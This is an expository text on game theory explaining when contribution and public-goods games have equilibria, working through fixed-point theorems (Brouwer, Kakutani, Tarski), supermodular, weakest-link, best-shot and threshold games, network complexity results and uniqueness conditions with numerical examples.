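When there is only one number to find, the intermediate value theorem is enough for the rest of the argument. Let f be a continuous function that takes amounts between 0 and M to amounts between 0 and M. The difference f(x) − x is zero or positive at x = 0, because f(0) cannot be below 0, and zero or negative at x = M, because f(M) cannot be above M. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero at some x from 0 to M, and there f(x) = x.

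Two-player games reduce to this case. Let f(x) = b₁(b₂(x)), player 1's best response to player 2's best response to x. If f(x) = x, then x and b₂(x) are best responses to each other. In the two-donor game, f(0) = b(6) = 3 and f(12) = b(0) = 6, so f(x) − x is 3 at x = 0 and −6 at x = 12. It crosses zero at x = 4.

The same proof covers any number of identical players if each cares only about her own contribution and the sum of the others'. Here f(x) is a player's best response when each of the other n − 1 players gives x. A fixed point of this f is an equilibrium in which everyone gives the same amount.

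With three or more players who differ, each responds to several numbers at once, and substituting one reaction function into another no longer leaves a single unknown. Brouwer's theorem covers this case because it holds in any finite number of dimensions. It states that any continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself has a fixed point. A set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The lists of feasible contributions form a box with one dimension for each player, and a box is convex. A ring is not, because the line between opposite points crosses the hole. A quarter turn of a ring has no fixed point, because the ring lacks the centre, the only point that stays in place when a full disc makes the same turn.

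Bergstrom, Blume and Varian used Brouwer's theorem to show that their model of voluntary giving has an equilibrium. Cornes and Hartley (2006), in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, reached the same result with a one-dimensional argument. They define a player's *replacement function* as the amount she would contribute if total contributions, including her own, equaled Q. An equilibrium total is then a value of Q at which all the players' replacement functions add up to Q.

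With the payoff of the two-donor game, a giver keeps exactly as much as the fund holds, so a donor with income m has the replacement function m − Q, or 0 if that is negative. Suppose three donors have incomes of 15, 12 and 3. At Q = 7.5, the total that the richest would provide alone, their replacement functions sum to 7.5 + 4.5 + 0 = 12, which is more than Q. At Q = 15 they sum to 0. The sum is continuous, so it must equal Q somewhere in between. It does so at Q = 9, where the gifts are 6, 3 and 0. Cornes and Hartley show that replacement functions in this model are continuous and never rise, so their sum equals Q only once and the equilibrium is unique.

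### When several contributions tie

Some natural games have payoffs with a flat top, which the single-peak premise rules out. Suppose two partners have 12 each and can put money into a joint venture in which each unit returns more when the other partner puts in more. A partner who invests x while the other invests y gets 12 − x + xy/6. Each additional unit changes this payoff by y/6 − 1, so the best response is to invest nothing if y is below 6 and everything if y is above 6. If y is 6, all amounts from 0 to 12 are equally good, so no single-valued function describes the partner's best responses.

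The Japanese mathematician Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem in 1941 to rules that assign a whole set to each point. Such a rule on a closed, bounded, convex set has a fixed point if two conditions hold:

- The set assigned to each point is convex and has at least one member.
- The graph of the rule is *closed*. If a sequence of inputs approaches some limit, and outputs assigned to them approach a limit too, then the limiting output is among those assigned to the limiting input.

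The argument about the cluster point z already proves the second condition for best responses, because it used the uniqueness of b(y*) only in its last step. For the first condition, a weaker assumption can replace the single peak. A payoff is *quasi-concave* in a player's own contribution if, for any two contributions, every amount between them gives a payoff at least as high as the lower of their two payoffs. If two contributions are both best, every amount between them is also best, so the best responses form an interval.

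The joint venture meets these conditions. The graph of a partner's best responses stays at 0 until y = 6, rises vertically to 12 there, and then stays at 12. The game has three equilibria: both partners invest nothing, both invest 6, or both invest 12. When both invest 6, each partner is indifferent among all amounts.

Kakutani's theorem reformulated a lemma that John von Neumann had proved in 1937 for a model of economic growth. Debreu (1975) called the theorem "the most powerful tool for proofs of existence in economics" and credited Nash with first using it to find a social equilibrium.

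### What Nash, Debreu, Glicksberg and Fan proved

Nash's theorem concerns games with a finite number of actions, such as paying or not paying. Such a set of actions is not convex, because nothing lies between the options, and applying the combined function B repeatedly may never reach a fixed point. An example is Matching Pennies with contributions of 0 or 1, where player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to differ. B takes (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), then to (1, 0) and back to (0, 0).

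Mixed strategies make each player's set of choices convex, because a player who contributes 1 with probability p can choose any p from 0 to 1. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem* (2015), point out that the remaining conditions then hold because a player's expected payoff is continuous in all the probabilities and linear in her own. Nash concluded from Kakutani's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, and he thanked David Gale for suggesting the theorem.

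A year later, in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), Nash gave a proof that needs only Brouwer's theorem. That theorem requires a continuous function, but best responses can jump. In Matching Pennies, the player who wants to match switches from always playing tails to always playing heads as soon as her opponent becomes more likely to play heads than tails. Nash therefore replaced the best-response rule with a continuous one. For each pure strategy, the new rule calculates how much the player would gain by switching to it from her current mix, counting a loss as zero. It adds each gain to that strategy's current probability, then scales the results so that they sum to 1.

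Suppose a player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise, and currently shows heads half the time. If her opponent always shows heads, her expected payoff is 0, and she would gain 1 by always showing heads too. Her new probability of heads is (1/2 + 1)/2 = 3/4. She moves only part of the way towards the better strategy, and the rule is continuous.

The map's fixed points are the equilibria. Any mix uses at least one pure strategy that does no better than the mix itself, so switching to that strategy gains nothing. If some other strategy offered a positive gain, scaling would shrink the probability of the strategy with no gain, and the mix would change. So at a fixed point no strategy offers a gain. Nash called this proof "a considerable improvement" on the earlier one.

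Neither proof guarantees an equilibrium in pure strategies. In *A social equilibrium existence theorem* (1952), Gérard Debreu proved that one exists if each player's choices form a closed, bounded, convex set, payoffs are continuous, and each payoff is quasi-concave in the player's own choice. These are the premises of the Kakutani argument above.

Debreu also let one player's options depend on what the others do, provided that the set of options changes without jumps. Suppose the fund in the two-donor game closes once it holds 6. If one donor gives 2, the other may give at most 4. Every split of 6 is then an equilibrium, because each donor would like to give at least as much as the limit allows. Dasgupta and Maskin give the example of a shopper whose budget depends on prices and on her employer's decisions. Kenneth Arrow and Debreu later used the theorem to prove that a competitive economy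 has an equilibrium.

Kakutani's theorem covers only spaces with finitely many dimensions, but the set of lotteries over every amount from 0 to 12 has infinitely many. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, extended the theorem to such spaces and concluded that a game with continuous payoffs and *compact* choice sets (for amounts of money, closed and bounded ones) has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, even if the payoffs have several peaks. Ky Fan extended Kakutani's theorem in the same way that year. Economists now often call the pure-strategy result the Debreu-Fan-Glicksberg theorem, the name used in MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.122 Problem Set #3*, where students are asked to prove it.

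### Without a bound

Suppose each player's payoff is (1 + y)x − x²/2, where x is her own contribution and y the other's, and there is no upper limit on contributions. The marginal payoff is 1 + y − x, so the reaction function is b(y) = 1 + y. Each player wants to contribute one more than the other. A fixed point would need x = 1 + y and y = 1 + x, so x = x + 2, which is impossible. The quadratic game with c = 1, whose reaction function is 2 + y, also has no fixed point. Neither does Cournot's example of copper and zinc sellers in which each seller's best price is always above the other's.

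The payoffs here are continuous and have a single peak, so the game lacks an equilibrium only because contributions are unbounded. If no player can contribute more than 10, the best response is 1 + y up to that limit, and both players contribute 10 in equilibrium.

Randomising does not help. Against a lottery with average ȳ, a player's expected payoff from contributing x is (1 + ȳ)x − x²/2, which has a single peak at 1 + ȳ. She would never want to randomise, so an equilibrium in mixed strategies would have to be a pure one, and there is none. (A lottery with an infinite average leaves her opponent's expected payoff, or her own, infinite or undefined.)

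The interval must also include its end points. Suppose the fund in the two-donor game accepts any gift below 4 but not 4 itself. Against a gift below 4, a donor would like to give more than 4, so she wants to give as close to 4 as possible. There is no largest number below 4, so she has no best response. Any lottery over the permitted gifts also does worse than some sure gift closer to 4.

Applied researchers often bound the players' choices and defend the bound as realistic. *Competitive Pricing Using Model-Based Bandits* uses Glicksberg's theorem to prove that an equilibrium exists. The proof depends on a floor and a ceiling for the profit margins that competing sellers quote, which the paper justifies by saying that such limits exist in practice.

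### Without a single peak

Player 1 wants the two contributions to match, and player 2 wants them to differ. Each can contribute any amount from 0 to 1. If player 1 contributes x and player 2 contributes y, player 1 gets −(x − y)² and player 2 gets (x − y)². Both payoffs are continuous, and each player's choices form a closed, bounded, convex set.

Player 1's best response is to copy player 2, so b₁(y) = y. Player 2 wants to be as far from player 1 as possible, so their best response is 1 if x is below 1/2 and 0 if x is above 1/2. At x = 1/2, both 0 and 1 are best responses, but nothing between them is, because player 2's payoff is lowest at y = x and rises toward both ends.

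An equilibrium would need y = x, because player 1 copies player 2, and it would need y to be 0 or 1, because player 2 always prefers one of these. But if both choose 0, player 2 prefers 1, and if both choose 1, player 2 prefers 0. In a diagram, player 1's reaction function is the diagonal of a square, and player 2's jumps from the top edge to the bottom at x = 1/2, so the two never meet. The intermediate value argument fails because player 2's best response minus x jumps from positive to negative at x = 1/2 without passing through zero. Kakutani's theorem does not apply either, because player 2's set of best responses at x = 1/2 is {0, 1}, which is not convex.

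Payoffs are continuous, so Glicksberg's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium. In one such equilibrium, player 1 contributes 1/2 and player 2 tosses a coin between 0 and 1. Player 1's best response to the coin toss is its average, 1/2. Against 1/2, player 2's best responses are 0 and 1, which both give a payoff of 1/4, so tossing the coin is also a best response. Randomising lets player 2's average contribution take every value between 0 and 1, which fills the gap between its two pure best responses.

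### Without continuity

Suppose a charity offers a prize worth 1 to whichever of two people gives more. Each may give any amount from 0 to 1, and the charity keeps both gifts. Neither cares what the charity does with the money. Someone who gives x gets 1 − x if she wins, −x if she loses and 1/2 − x if they tie and split the prize. If she raises her gift from just below her rival's to just above it, her payoff jumps by almost 1.

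No pair of gifts is a pure-strategy equilibrium. If the gifts differ, the larger giver could give a little less and still win. If both give the same amount below 1, either could add a little and take the whole prize instead of half. If both give 1, each loses 1/2 and would do better giving nothing. A person has no best response to a gift below 1, because she wants to give slightly more and there is no smallest amount above it.

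There is nonetheless a mixed equilibrium, in which each person draws her gift uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Someone who gives x against such a rival wins with probability x, so her expected payoff is x − x = 0. Since this holds for every x from 0 to 1, drawing her own gift at random is also a best response. On average, the two gifts add up to 1, the value of the prize.

This contest breaks the single-peak premise as well as the continuity premise, because a person facing a gift of 0.5 has one peak at giving nothing and another just above 0.5. Reny (2020), in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, recounts an example by Maurice Sion in which only continuity fails. Each of two players chooses a number from 0 to 1. Player 1 gets 1 by choosing 0 when player 2's number is at most 1/2, or by choosing 1 when it is above 1/2, and gets 0 otherwise. Player 2's payoff is always the negative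 of player 1's.

Each payoff is quasi-concave in the player's own choice, and the choices are bounded. But player 1 can get a payoff of 1 against any choice by player 2, and player 2 can keep player 1's payoff at 0 whatever player 1 chooses, so one of them always wants to change their choice. If each chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, player 1 gets 1/2 on average and neither can do better by changing strategy.

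Glicksberg's theorem does not cover the contest or Sion's game, and their mixed equilibria had to be calculated directly. Reny lists several ordinary situations with jumps of this kind, including bidding in an auction and slightly undercutting a competitor's price. He notes that in these situations Nash's and Glicksberg's theorems cannot guarantee even a mixed equilibrium, though later theorems often can.

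### Equilibria that exist anyway

The premises are sufficient for a pure equilibrium, but none of them is necessary. The quadratic game with c = 1/4 has no upper limit on contributions, but it has an equilibrium in which both players contribute 8/3. If the other player contributes at most 4, the best response is at most 3, so the theorem guarantees an equilibrium in the interval from 0 to 4, which is also an equilibrium of the unlimited game. With c = 1, no such interval exists, because the best response to an interval's upper end is always outside the interval.

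Now suppose the two donors can give only whole dollars, so their strategy sets are no longer convex. Two gifts of 4 are still an equilibrium, and gifts of 3 and 5 are now one too, because the most a donor can get against 3 is 56, by giving either 4 or 5, and the most she can get against 5 is 72, by giving either 3 or 4.

An equilibrium can exist even when payoffs jump. Suppose two neighbours can build a well that costs 12 and is worth 10 to each of them. If their payments total less than 12, they lose the money and get no well. A neighbour who expects the other to pay less than 2 does best to pay nothing. Once the expected payment passes 2, her best response jumps to nearly 10, the amount needed to bring the total to 12. Both paying 6 is still an equilibrium, because each gets 4, paying less would lose the well, and paying more would waste money. The contest for the prize has no such equilibrium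 because the winner has to give strictly more than her rival and there is no least amount that does it, whereas a total of exactly 12 is enough to build the well.

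## Existence when best responses jump

A player who has to pay a start-up cost may give nothing until the others give enough, and then give a large amount. Her reaction function jumps, so Brouwer's theorem does not apply, and Kakutani's applies only if every amount inside the jump is also a best response. Many games of this kind still have an equilibrium in pure strategies. The proofs use the direction in which best responses move as the others give more, instead of continuity.

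### Tarski's theorem

Take the quadratic game with c = 1/4, cap contributions at 4, and charge 3.125 to anyone who contributes. The best positive contribution is still 2 + y/4, where y is the other player's contribution, but a player may now prefer to give nothing. Before the charge, giving 2 + y/4 raises her payoff by (2 + y/4)²/2 compared with giving nothing. This gain rises from 2 at y = 0 to 3.125 at y = 2. The best response is therefore 0 if y is below 2, and 2 + y/4 if y is above 2. At y = 2, giving 0 and giving 2.5 are equally good and everything in between is worse, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply.

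The game has two equilibria all the same. In one, both players give 0, and in the other, both give 8/3. The logician Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, proved a theorem that covers such cases. In one dimension, it concerns a function f that takes amounts between 0 and M to amounts between 0 and M and never falls as its input rises. Any such function has a fixed point, however many jumps it has. The proof is short:

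1. Let S be the set of amounts x for which f(x) ≥ x. It contains 0, because f(0) cannot be negative. Let u be the least upper bound of S, which is the smallest number that no member of S exceeds.
2. Take any x in S. Since x ≤ u and f never falls, f(x) ≤ f(u). Since x ≤ f(x), it follows that x ≤ f(u). No member of S exceeds f(u), so u ≤ f(u).
3. Apply f to both sides to get f(u) ≤ f(f(u)). This means that f(u) belongs to S, so f(u) ≤ u.
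4. Steps 2 and 3 together give f(u) = u.

In the game with the start-up charge, S consists of 0 and the amounts from 2 to 8/3 (counting 2.5 as the best response to 2), so u = 8/3. Every fixed point belongs to S, so u is always the largest fixed point. Reversing the inequalities in the argument gives the smallest, which here is 0.

The graph of f starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. An upward jump cannot take the graph from above the diagonal to below it, so the graph must meet the diagonal somewhere.

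Tarski's full theorem holds in any *complete lattice*, an ordered set in which every subset has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Lists of contributions form one if we count a list as higher than another when every entry is at least as high. The lists (2, 4) and (4, 2) are then not comparable, but their least upper bound is (4, 4) and their greatest lower bound is (2, 2). The four steps work for lists as they do for numbers. If no player's best response falls when others give more, the combined function B never falls either, so it has a fixed point.

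### Supermodular games

To use the theorem, we need to show from the payoffs that best responses never fall. A payoff has *increasing differences* if the gain from moving to a higher contribution never shrinks when others give more. For smooth payoffs, this means the cross derivative is never negative. The start-up charge doesn't affect this condition, because a player who starts to contribute pays the same 3.125 whatever the other player does.

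Suppose x is a best response when the others give y. Then x yields at least as high a payoff as any smaller contribution z. If the others give more than y, the advantage of x over z cannot shrink, so no contribution below x can yield a higher payoff than x. The player's largest best response therefore never falls as the others give more. If there are several best responses, we can pick the largest and apply Tarski's theorem to the resulting function.

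Games with this property are called *supermodular*. Donald Topkis introduced them in 1979 and proved that they have a largest and a smallest pure equilibrium. Xavier Vives brought them into economics in the 1980s. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) lists arms races, bank runs and the adoption of new technology among the applications. In a bank run, for example, a depositor has more reason to withdraw her money when others are withdrawing theirs. Milgrom and Roberts's definition also lets each player choose several amounts at once, provided that raising one never makes raising another less worthwhile.

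Supermodularity guarantees an equilibrium even if payoffs have more than one peak. The guarantee also holds if players can give only whole dollars, because the proof does not use the amounts in between.

The smallest and largest equilibria also limit what players might reasonably do outside equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts proved that in any supermodular game, if we repeatedly delete every strategy that pays less than some other strategy whatever the opponents do, the remaining strategies lie between these two equilibria. In the game with the start-up charge, nobody gives more than 4, so giving more than 3 is always worse than giving 3. Once both players know that, giving more than 2.75 is worse than giving 2.75, and the upper limit keeps falling towards 8/3.

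If each player gains when others give more, everybody likes the largest equilibrium best. The others give at least as much there as in any smaller equilibrium, so a player who switched to the amount she gives in the smaller one would do at least as well as she does in that equilibrium. Her actual choice is at least as good as switching, because it is a best response. With the start-up charge, each player gets about 3.1 when both give 8/3 and nothing when both give 0.

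### The weakest link

Suppose that two households each build part of a dyke. Water comes in over the lower part, so the smaller contribution determines how well the dyke protects both of them. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this a *weakest-link* game. With incomes of 12 and the payoff from the two-donor game, it becomes

(12 − x) × min(x, y),

where min(x, y) is the smaller of the two contributions. Giving more than the other household is a waste. A household that gives no more than the other gets (12 − x)x, which rises until x = 6. Its best response is to match the other's contribution up to 6 and to give 6 if the other gives more.

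The reaction function never falls, so Tarski's theorem applies. Here it runs along the diagonal from 0 to 6, so any common contribution in that range is an equilibrium. If both give 2, each gets a payoff of 20, and if both give 6, each gets 36. Cornes and Hartley show that this holds for any number of players and a wide range of preferences. Each player has an amount she would choose if she alone determined the level, and any common contribution up to the lowest of these amounts is an equilibrium. If one household had an income of 8 instead of 12, it would want no more than 4, and the equilibria would run from 0 to 4.

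This payoff does not quite have increasing differences. Raising one's own contribution from 3 to 4 lowers one's payoff by 1 if the other household gives 1, and by 2 if it gives 2. This is harmless because the best response still never falls as the other household gives more. Vives and Vravosinos (2024) point out in their survey, *Strategic complementarity in games*, that most results about supermodular games need only this property of the best responses.

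### One supplier is enough

Now suppose that only the largest contribution counts. If several laboratories look for a vaccine and everybody can use the best one, the others' work adds nothing. In Hirshleifer's terms this is a *best-shot* game, and with incomes of 12 the payoff is

(12 − x) × max(x, y).

A player who provides the good herself gives 6 and gets 36. A player who gives nothing gets 12y. Providing is therefore better than giving nothing if y is below 3 and worse if y is above 3. The reaction function drops from 6 to 0 at y = 3, where 0 and 6 tie and every amount between them is worse.

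Kakutani's theorem does not apply because {0, 6} is not convex, and Tarski's does not apply directly because best responses fall as the other player gives more. With two players, we can solve this by describing player 2's choice as what she keeps instead of what she gives. Player 1 then gives more when player 2 keeps more, and player 2 keeps more when player 1 gives more, so both best responses rise and Tarski's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. Vives used this reversal for two Cournot sellers.

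If b₁ and b₂ both never rise, their reversals cancel out, so b₁(b₂(x)), player 1's best response to player 2's best response to x, never falls. In the best-shot game, it equals 0 when x is below 3 and 6 when x is above 3. Its fixed points are 0 and 6, so in each equilibrium one player gives 6 and the other gives nothing. The giver gets 36 and the other gets 72. The players have the same payoff function, but they never contribute the same amount in equilibrium, because the reaction function jumps down across the diagonal.

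Cornes and Hartley find that a player can gain by paying to avoid being the giver. If both players have incomes of 8, the giver provides 4 and gets a payoff of 16, while the other gets 32. Suppose the expected giver transfers 4 of her income to the other player before the game. Their incomes are then 4 and 12, and in the only equilibrium the richer player provides 6. The player who made the transfer gets 24 and the other gets 36, so both are better off.

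### The ring of three

With three players, reversing the order of one player's choices does not make all the best responses increasing. Whichever players we reverse, at least two of the three are either both reversed or both unreversed, so each one's best response still falls as the other's choice rises. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the reversal makes a linear Cournot game supermodular with two sellers, but not with more.

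When best responses jump, the existence proof fails, and there may be no pure-strategy equilibrium. Suppose that Ann, Beth and Carol sit in a ring, and each can contribute or not. Contributing costs 4, and a player gets a benefit of 10 if she or the next player in the ring contributes. Ann benefits from Beth's contribution, Beth from Carol's, and Carol from Ann's. Each player's best response is therefore to contribute exactly when the next player does not.

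- If Ann contributes, Beth must not be contributing. Beth would abstain only if Carol contributed, and Carol would contribute only if Ann did not.
- If Ann does not contribute, Beth must be contributing. Beth would contribute only if Carol did not, and Carol would abstain only if Ann contributed.

Both cases end in a contradiction, so there is no pure-strategy equilibrium. The choice reverses three times around the ring, so contributing would require the same player not to contribute, and vice versa. The same happens in every ring with an odd number of players. In a ring of four, the reversals cancel out, and alternate players contribute in equilibrium.

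The ring of three has a mixed equilibrium in which each player contributes with probability 0.6. Contributing then gives 6 for certain, and not contributing gives 10 with probability 0.6, so the expected payoffs are equal. The lack of a pure-strategy equilibrium also depends on the all-or-nothing choice. If each player in the ring had the continuous reaction function 2 − y/2, all three would contribute 4/3 in equilibrium.

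### When only the total matters

If Ann, Beth and Carol are in one room, a contribution from any of them benefits all three. Each still contributes only if nobody else does, but because all three now respond to the same total, there is an equilibrium in which Ann contributes and the others do not.

William Novshek showed in 1985 that this guarantees an equilibrium among Cournot sellers whose best quantities fall as the others' total rises, even if the best quantities jump. Kukushkin (2015), in *Cournot tâtonnement in aggregative games with monotone best responses*, credits Novshek as the first to notice that aggregation matters for existence. Kukushkin had refined the result in 1994 and also covered whole-number choices. Novshek worked with a "backward reaction mapping", which can give several amounts for the same total. Cornes and Hartley describe it in *Joint Production Games and Share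 Functions* as a more general form of the replacement function.

For yes-or-no contributions, the result has an easy proof. Suppose each player is willing to contribute as long as fewer than t others do, where t can differ between players. Line the players up from the highest t to the lowest, and let them join one at a time until someone refuses. The last player to join was willing to contribute alongside all the others who joined, and their t's are at least as high as hers, so they are all willing too. Everyone still in line has a t no higher than that of the player who refused, so they would refuse too. Nobody wants to change her choice, so this is an equilibrium.

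The general case needs another idea, which Kukushkin attributes to Huang, Dubey, Haimanko, Zapechelnyuk and Jensen. We look for a single function P of all the contributions that each player maximizes, as far as her own contribution goes, by playing her best response. In the two-donor game, x is the best response to a gift of 12 − 2x. Take a function with that slope, which is 12x − x², and do the same for the other donor. Then subtract the product of the two gifts:

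P = 12x − x² + 12y − y² − xy.

The derivative of P with respect to x is 12 − 2x − y, which is zero exactly when x = 6 − y/2. P is continuous and the gifts are bounded, so P has a maximum, and at a maximum each gift is a best response to the other. Here the maximum is at (4, 4).

With more players, we subtract the product of every pair of contributions. The terms that contain player i's contribution then add up to her contribution times the sum of everybody else's, so the argument requires that she respond only to that sum. Her best response must also fall as the sum rises, because otherwise the function with the required slope would have a minimum where we need a maximum.

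The method still works when best responses jump. In the two-player best-shot game, each player's best response jumps when the other gives 3, and the same recipe gives P = 3x + 3y − xy for gifts between 0 and 6. P reaches its maximum of 18 when one player gives 6 and the other gives nothing. If one player gives exactly 3, P is the same for every gift by the other, including gifts that are not best responses. But if two players both gave amounts inside their jumps, they could raise P by moving slightly in opposite directions, so at most one player gives such an amount at a maximum. She can move to either end of her jump without changing P, and the result is an equilibrium.

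### How hard it is to tell

In a network, players respond to their own neighbours' contributions rather than to a common total. A yes-or-no best-shot game then always has a pure equilibrium if benefits run both ways, but may not otherwise. When they do, an equilibrium can be found by going through the players one by one and having each contribute only if none of her neighbours already does. The result is an equilibrium because no two contributors are neighbours and everyone else has a neighbour who contributes.

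Many benefits flow in only one direction, as when clean air in one city helps the cities downwind but not those upwind. Papadimitriou and Peng (2021), in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks*, studied networks of this kind and proved that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is *NP-complete*. A proposed equilibrium is easy to check, but a fast method for deciding whether one exists would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

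Their proof uses the ring of three as a building block. It starts from a standard NP-complete problem called 3SAT, which gives a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true, and asks whether all the conditions can hold together. Papadimitriou and Peng turn any such list into a network:

- Two players who benefit from each other represent a statement. Exactly one of them contributes in equilibrium, and which one it is tells us whether the statement is true. A chain of further players copies this choice to wherever the network needs it.
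- For each condition, one player, Dora, benefits from the three players who stand for its statements. She contributes only if none of them does. Another player, Emma, benefits from Dora, so Emma contributes exactly when at least one of the three statements is true.
- One member of a ring of three also benefits from Emma. If Emma contributes, that member abstains, and the other two can settle on one contributing and one abstaining. If Emma does not contribute, the ring has no pure equilibrium.

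The whole network therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when all the conditions can hold together. The problem remains hard even when each player benefits from at most three others and provides benefits to at most three.

Papadimitriou and Peng also let the benefit depend on how many contributors a player has access to, counting herself. They found only three kinds of benefit for which it is easy to decide whether a pure-strategy equilibrium exists, assuming that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. If the first contribution is worth no more than its cost, nobody contributing is an equilibrium, and if every additional contribution is worth its cost, everybody contributing is one. In the third case, odd-numbered contributions are worth their cost and even-numbered ones are not. A player then contributes when an even number of the others she benefits from do, and a computer can quickly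 solve the resulting equations using the rules for odd and even numbers.

Mixed equilibria always exist in these games, but they can be hard to find. Papadimitriou and Peng showed that even approximate equilibria are hard to compute when the permitted error is small enough. *Tight Inapproximability of Nash Equilibria in Public Goods Games* (2024) extends this result to any error below 1/2, which is large given that having the good is worth 1. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (2025) considers contributors who can share with only some of their neighbours. In that setting, pure equilibria always exist if links run both ways but may not exist in directed networks. The paper also separates the easy cases from the hard ones.

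### A good with a threshold

The well that two neighbours could build for 12 is a *threshold game*, in which the good exists only if contributions reach its cost. Suppose the good costs 10 and is worth 6 to each of two players, and contributions are again not refunded. A player who gives x while the other gives y gets 6 − x if x + y is at least 10, and −x otherwise.

As with the well, the best response is to give nothing when the other player's contribution y is below 4, and to give exactly the missing amount, 10 − y, when y is between 4 and 10. At y = 4, giving 0 and giving 6 both yield a payoff of 0, so the reaction function jumps from 0 to 6. It then slopes down to 0 at y = 10.

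None of the theorems covers this game as a whole. The payoffs jump at the threshold, and the best responses to 4 form the set {0, 6}, which is not convex, so Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems do not apply. The reaction function rises in one place and falls in another, so Tarski's theorem does not apply, even after reversing the order of one player's choices. Novshek's result does not apply either, because it requires best responses that never rise.

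The equilibria are still easy to find. Neither player will pay 10 alone for something worth 6 to her, so (0, 0) is an equilibrium. No other pair totaling less than 10 is an equilibrium, because anyone who contributed would do better by giving nothing. If the total is more than 10, someone can save money by giving less. The remaining equilibria add up to exactly 10. Neither player will pay more than 6, so each must pay at least 4, and every such split is an equilibrium. At (5, 5) each player gets 1, and at (4, 6) the first gets 2 and the second gets 0.

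These splits exist because the jump lies at the edge of the range from 4 to 6. When both players give amounts in this range, the best response 10 − y also lies in it and changes continuously (taking 6 as the response to 4). Brouwer's theorem therefore applies to this range, though not to the whole game, and a fixed point there is an equilibrium of the whole game. There are many fixed points because the two reaction functions coincide. If 10 − y is player 1's best response to y, then y is also player 2's best response to 10 − y.

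The equilibrium in which both give 5 also follows from the fact that a function whose jumps are all upward must meet the diagonal, even if it rises in some places and falls in others. Tarski credits A. P. Morse with an observation in 1949 that led to this version of the theorem. Vives and Vravosinos note that economists have rediscovered the argument several times for games with identical players. For gifts from 0 to 10 in the threshold game, the theorem guarantees only that some equilibrium with equal gifts exists, which could be (0, 0). For gifts from 4 to 10, it gives (5, 5), because the best response to 4 can be 6, which is above the diagonal, and the best response to 10 is 0, which is below it.

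Refunds change the equilibria in which the players fail to build. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, analysed a streetlight funded by voluntary contributions, which are returned in full if the total is too low. With the numbers above, the same splits of 10 are still equilibria. But because failed offers are refunded, any pair of offers of at most 4 each is also an equilibrium in which the light is not built.

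Bagnoli and Lipman argue that these failures are fragile. Offering more than 6 is never better than offering 6 and sometimes worse, so they assume that nobody does it, even by mistake. An offer below 4 then never gets the light built, while a higher offer might, and it is refunded if it doesn't. Once both players offer more than 4, either would gain by paying whatever is missing. Bagnoli and Lipman find that the only equilibria left are those in which the players build the light and pay exactly its cost. The argument depends on the refund. Without it, a player who expects the other to give nothing loses money on any positive offer, so (0, 0) survives.

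## How many equilibria there are

In the game where two players must raise 10 between them, every split in which each pays between 4 and 6 is an equilibrium, but the two-donor game has only one equilibrium. The theory predicts what each player will give if a contribution game has one equilibrium, but only narrows the possibilities if it has several. The slopes of the reaction functions largely determine whether a game has one equilibrium or several.

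### Two players

A contribution x by player 1 is part of an equilibrium exactly when f(x) = x, where f(x) is his best response to player 2's best response to x. If x rises by one unit, player 2 changes her contribution by the slope of her reaction function, and player 1's best response changes by that amount times the slope of his. The slope of f is therefore the product of the two players' slopes.

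Suppose x and x′ are distinct fixed points of f. Then f(x) − f(x′) = x − x′, so the average slope of f between them is 1. This is impossible if the slope of f, which is the product of the reaction functions' slopes, is less than 1 everywhere. In that case the reaction functions cross at most once.

Economists often require the product of the reaction functions' slopes to be less than 1 in absolute value, which also helps them determine whether step-by-step adjustment reaches the equilibrium. For uniqueness, it is enough that the product is less than 1. If the product is negative, one reaction function rises and the other falls, so they cannot cross twice.

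The product is 1/4 in the two-donor game and c² in the quadratic game, so the quadratic game has at most one equilibrium whenever c lies between −1 and 1. When c = −2, the reaction function is 2 − 2y, or 0 if y is above 1, and there are three equilibria:

| Contributions | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| 2/3 and 2/3 | 0.89 and 0.89 |
| 2 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 and 2 |

Both players prefer either lopsided equilibrium to the equal one, because their contributions interfere so badly that one contributor is better than two. But the game doesn't determine which player should contribute.

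When c = −1, the product of the slopes is 1 and both reaction functions are the line x + y = 2, so every way of splitting a total of 2 between the two players is an equilibrium.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If c = 2 and neither player can contribute more than 10, the product of the slopes is 4 wherever the cap does not bind, but the only equilibrium is for both to contribute 10.

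### Rosen's condition for many players

With more players, small individual slopes no longer guarantee a unique equilibrium, or even that one exists. Suppose five players each have the reaction function 2 + y/4, where y is the sum of the other four contributions. If everyone contributes x, each wants to contribute x + 2, so there is no equilibrium.

One remedy is to put all the slopes in a matrix, with a row and a column for each player. According to *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025), the equilibrium is unique if players have linear responses and the matrix's *spectral radius*, a measure of how much it can magnify a change when applied repeatedly, is below 1. If every player responds with the same slope to the sum of the others' contributions, the spectral radius is the size of that slope times the number of other players. With slopes of 1/4, it reaches 1 when there are five players.

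This test can fail in donation games that have a unique equilibrium. When the two-donor game is extended to four people, each donor's slope is −1/2 and the spectral radius is 1.5, yet the equilibrium is unique. J. B. Rosen's 1965 condition, *diagonal strict concavity*, guarantees uniqueness in this case. *Networked Digital Public Goods Games with Heterogeneous Players and Convex Costs* (Cheng, Deng and Ma, 2025) builds on this condition to study goods such as open-source software.

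When contributions change from one list to another, each player has a change in contribution and a change in marginal payoff. Rosen's condition requires that the products of these two changes, added up with a fixed positive weight for each player, give a negative sum for every pair of different lists. Roughly, when players contribute more, their marginal payoffs must on balance fall.

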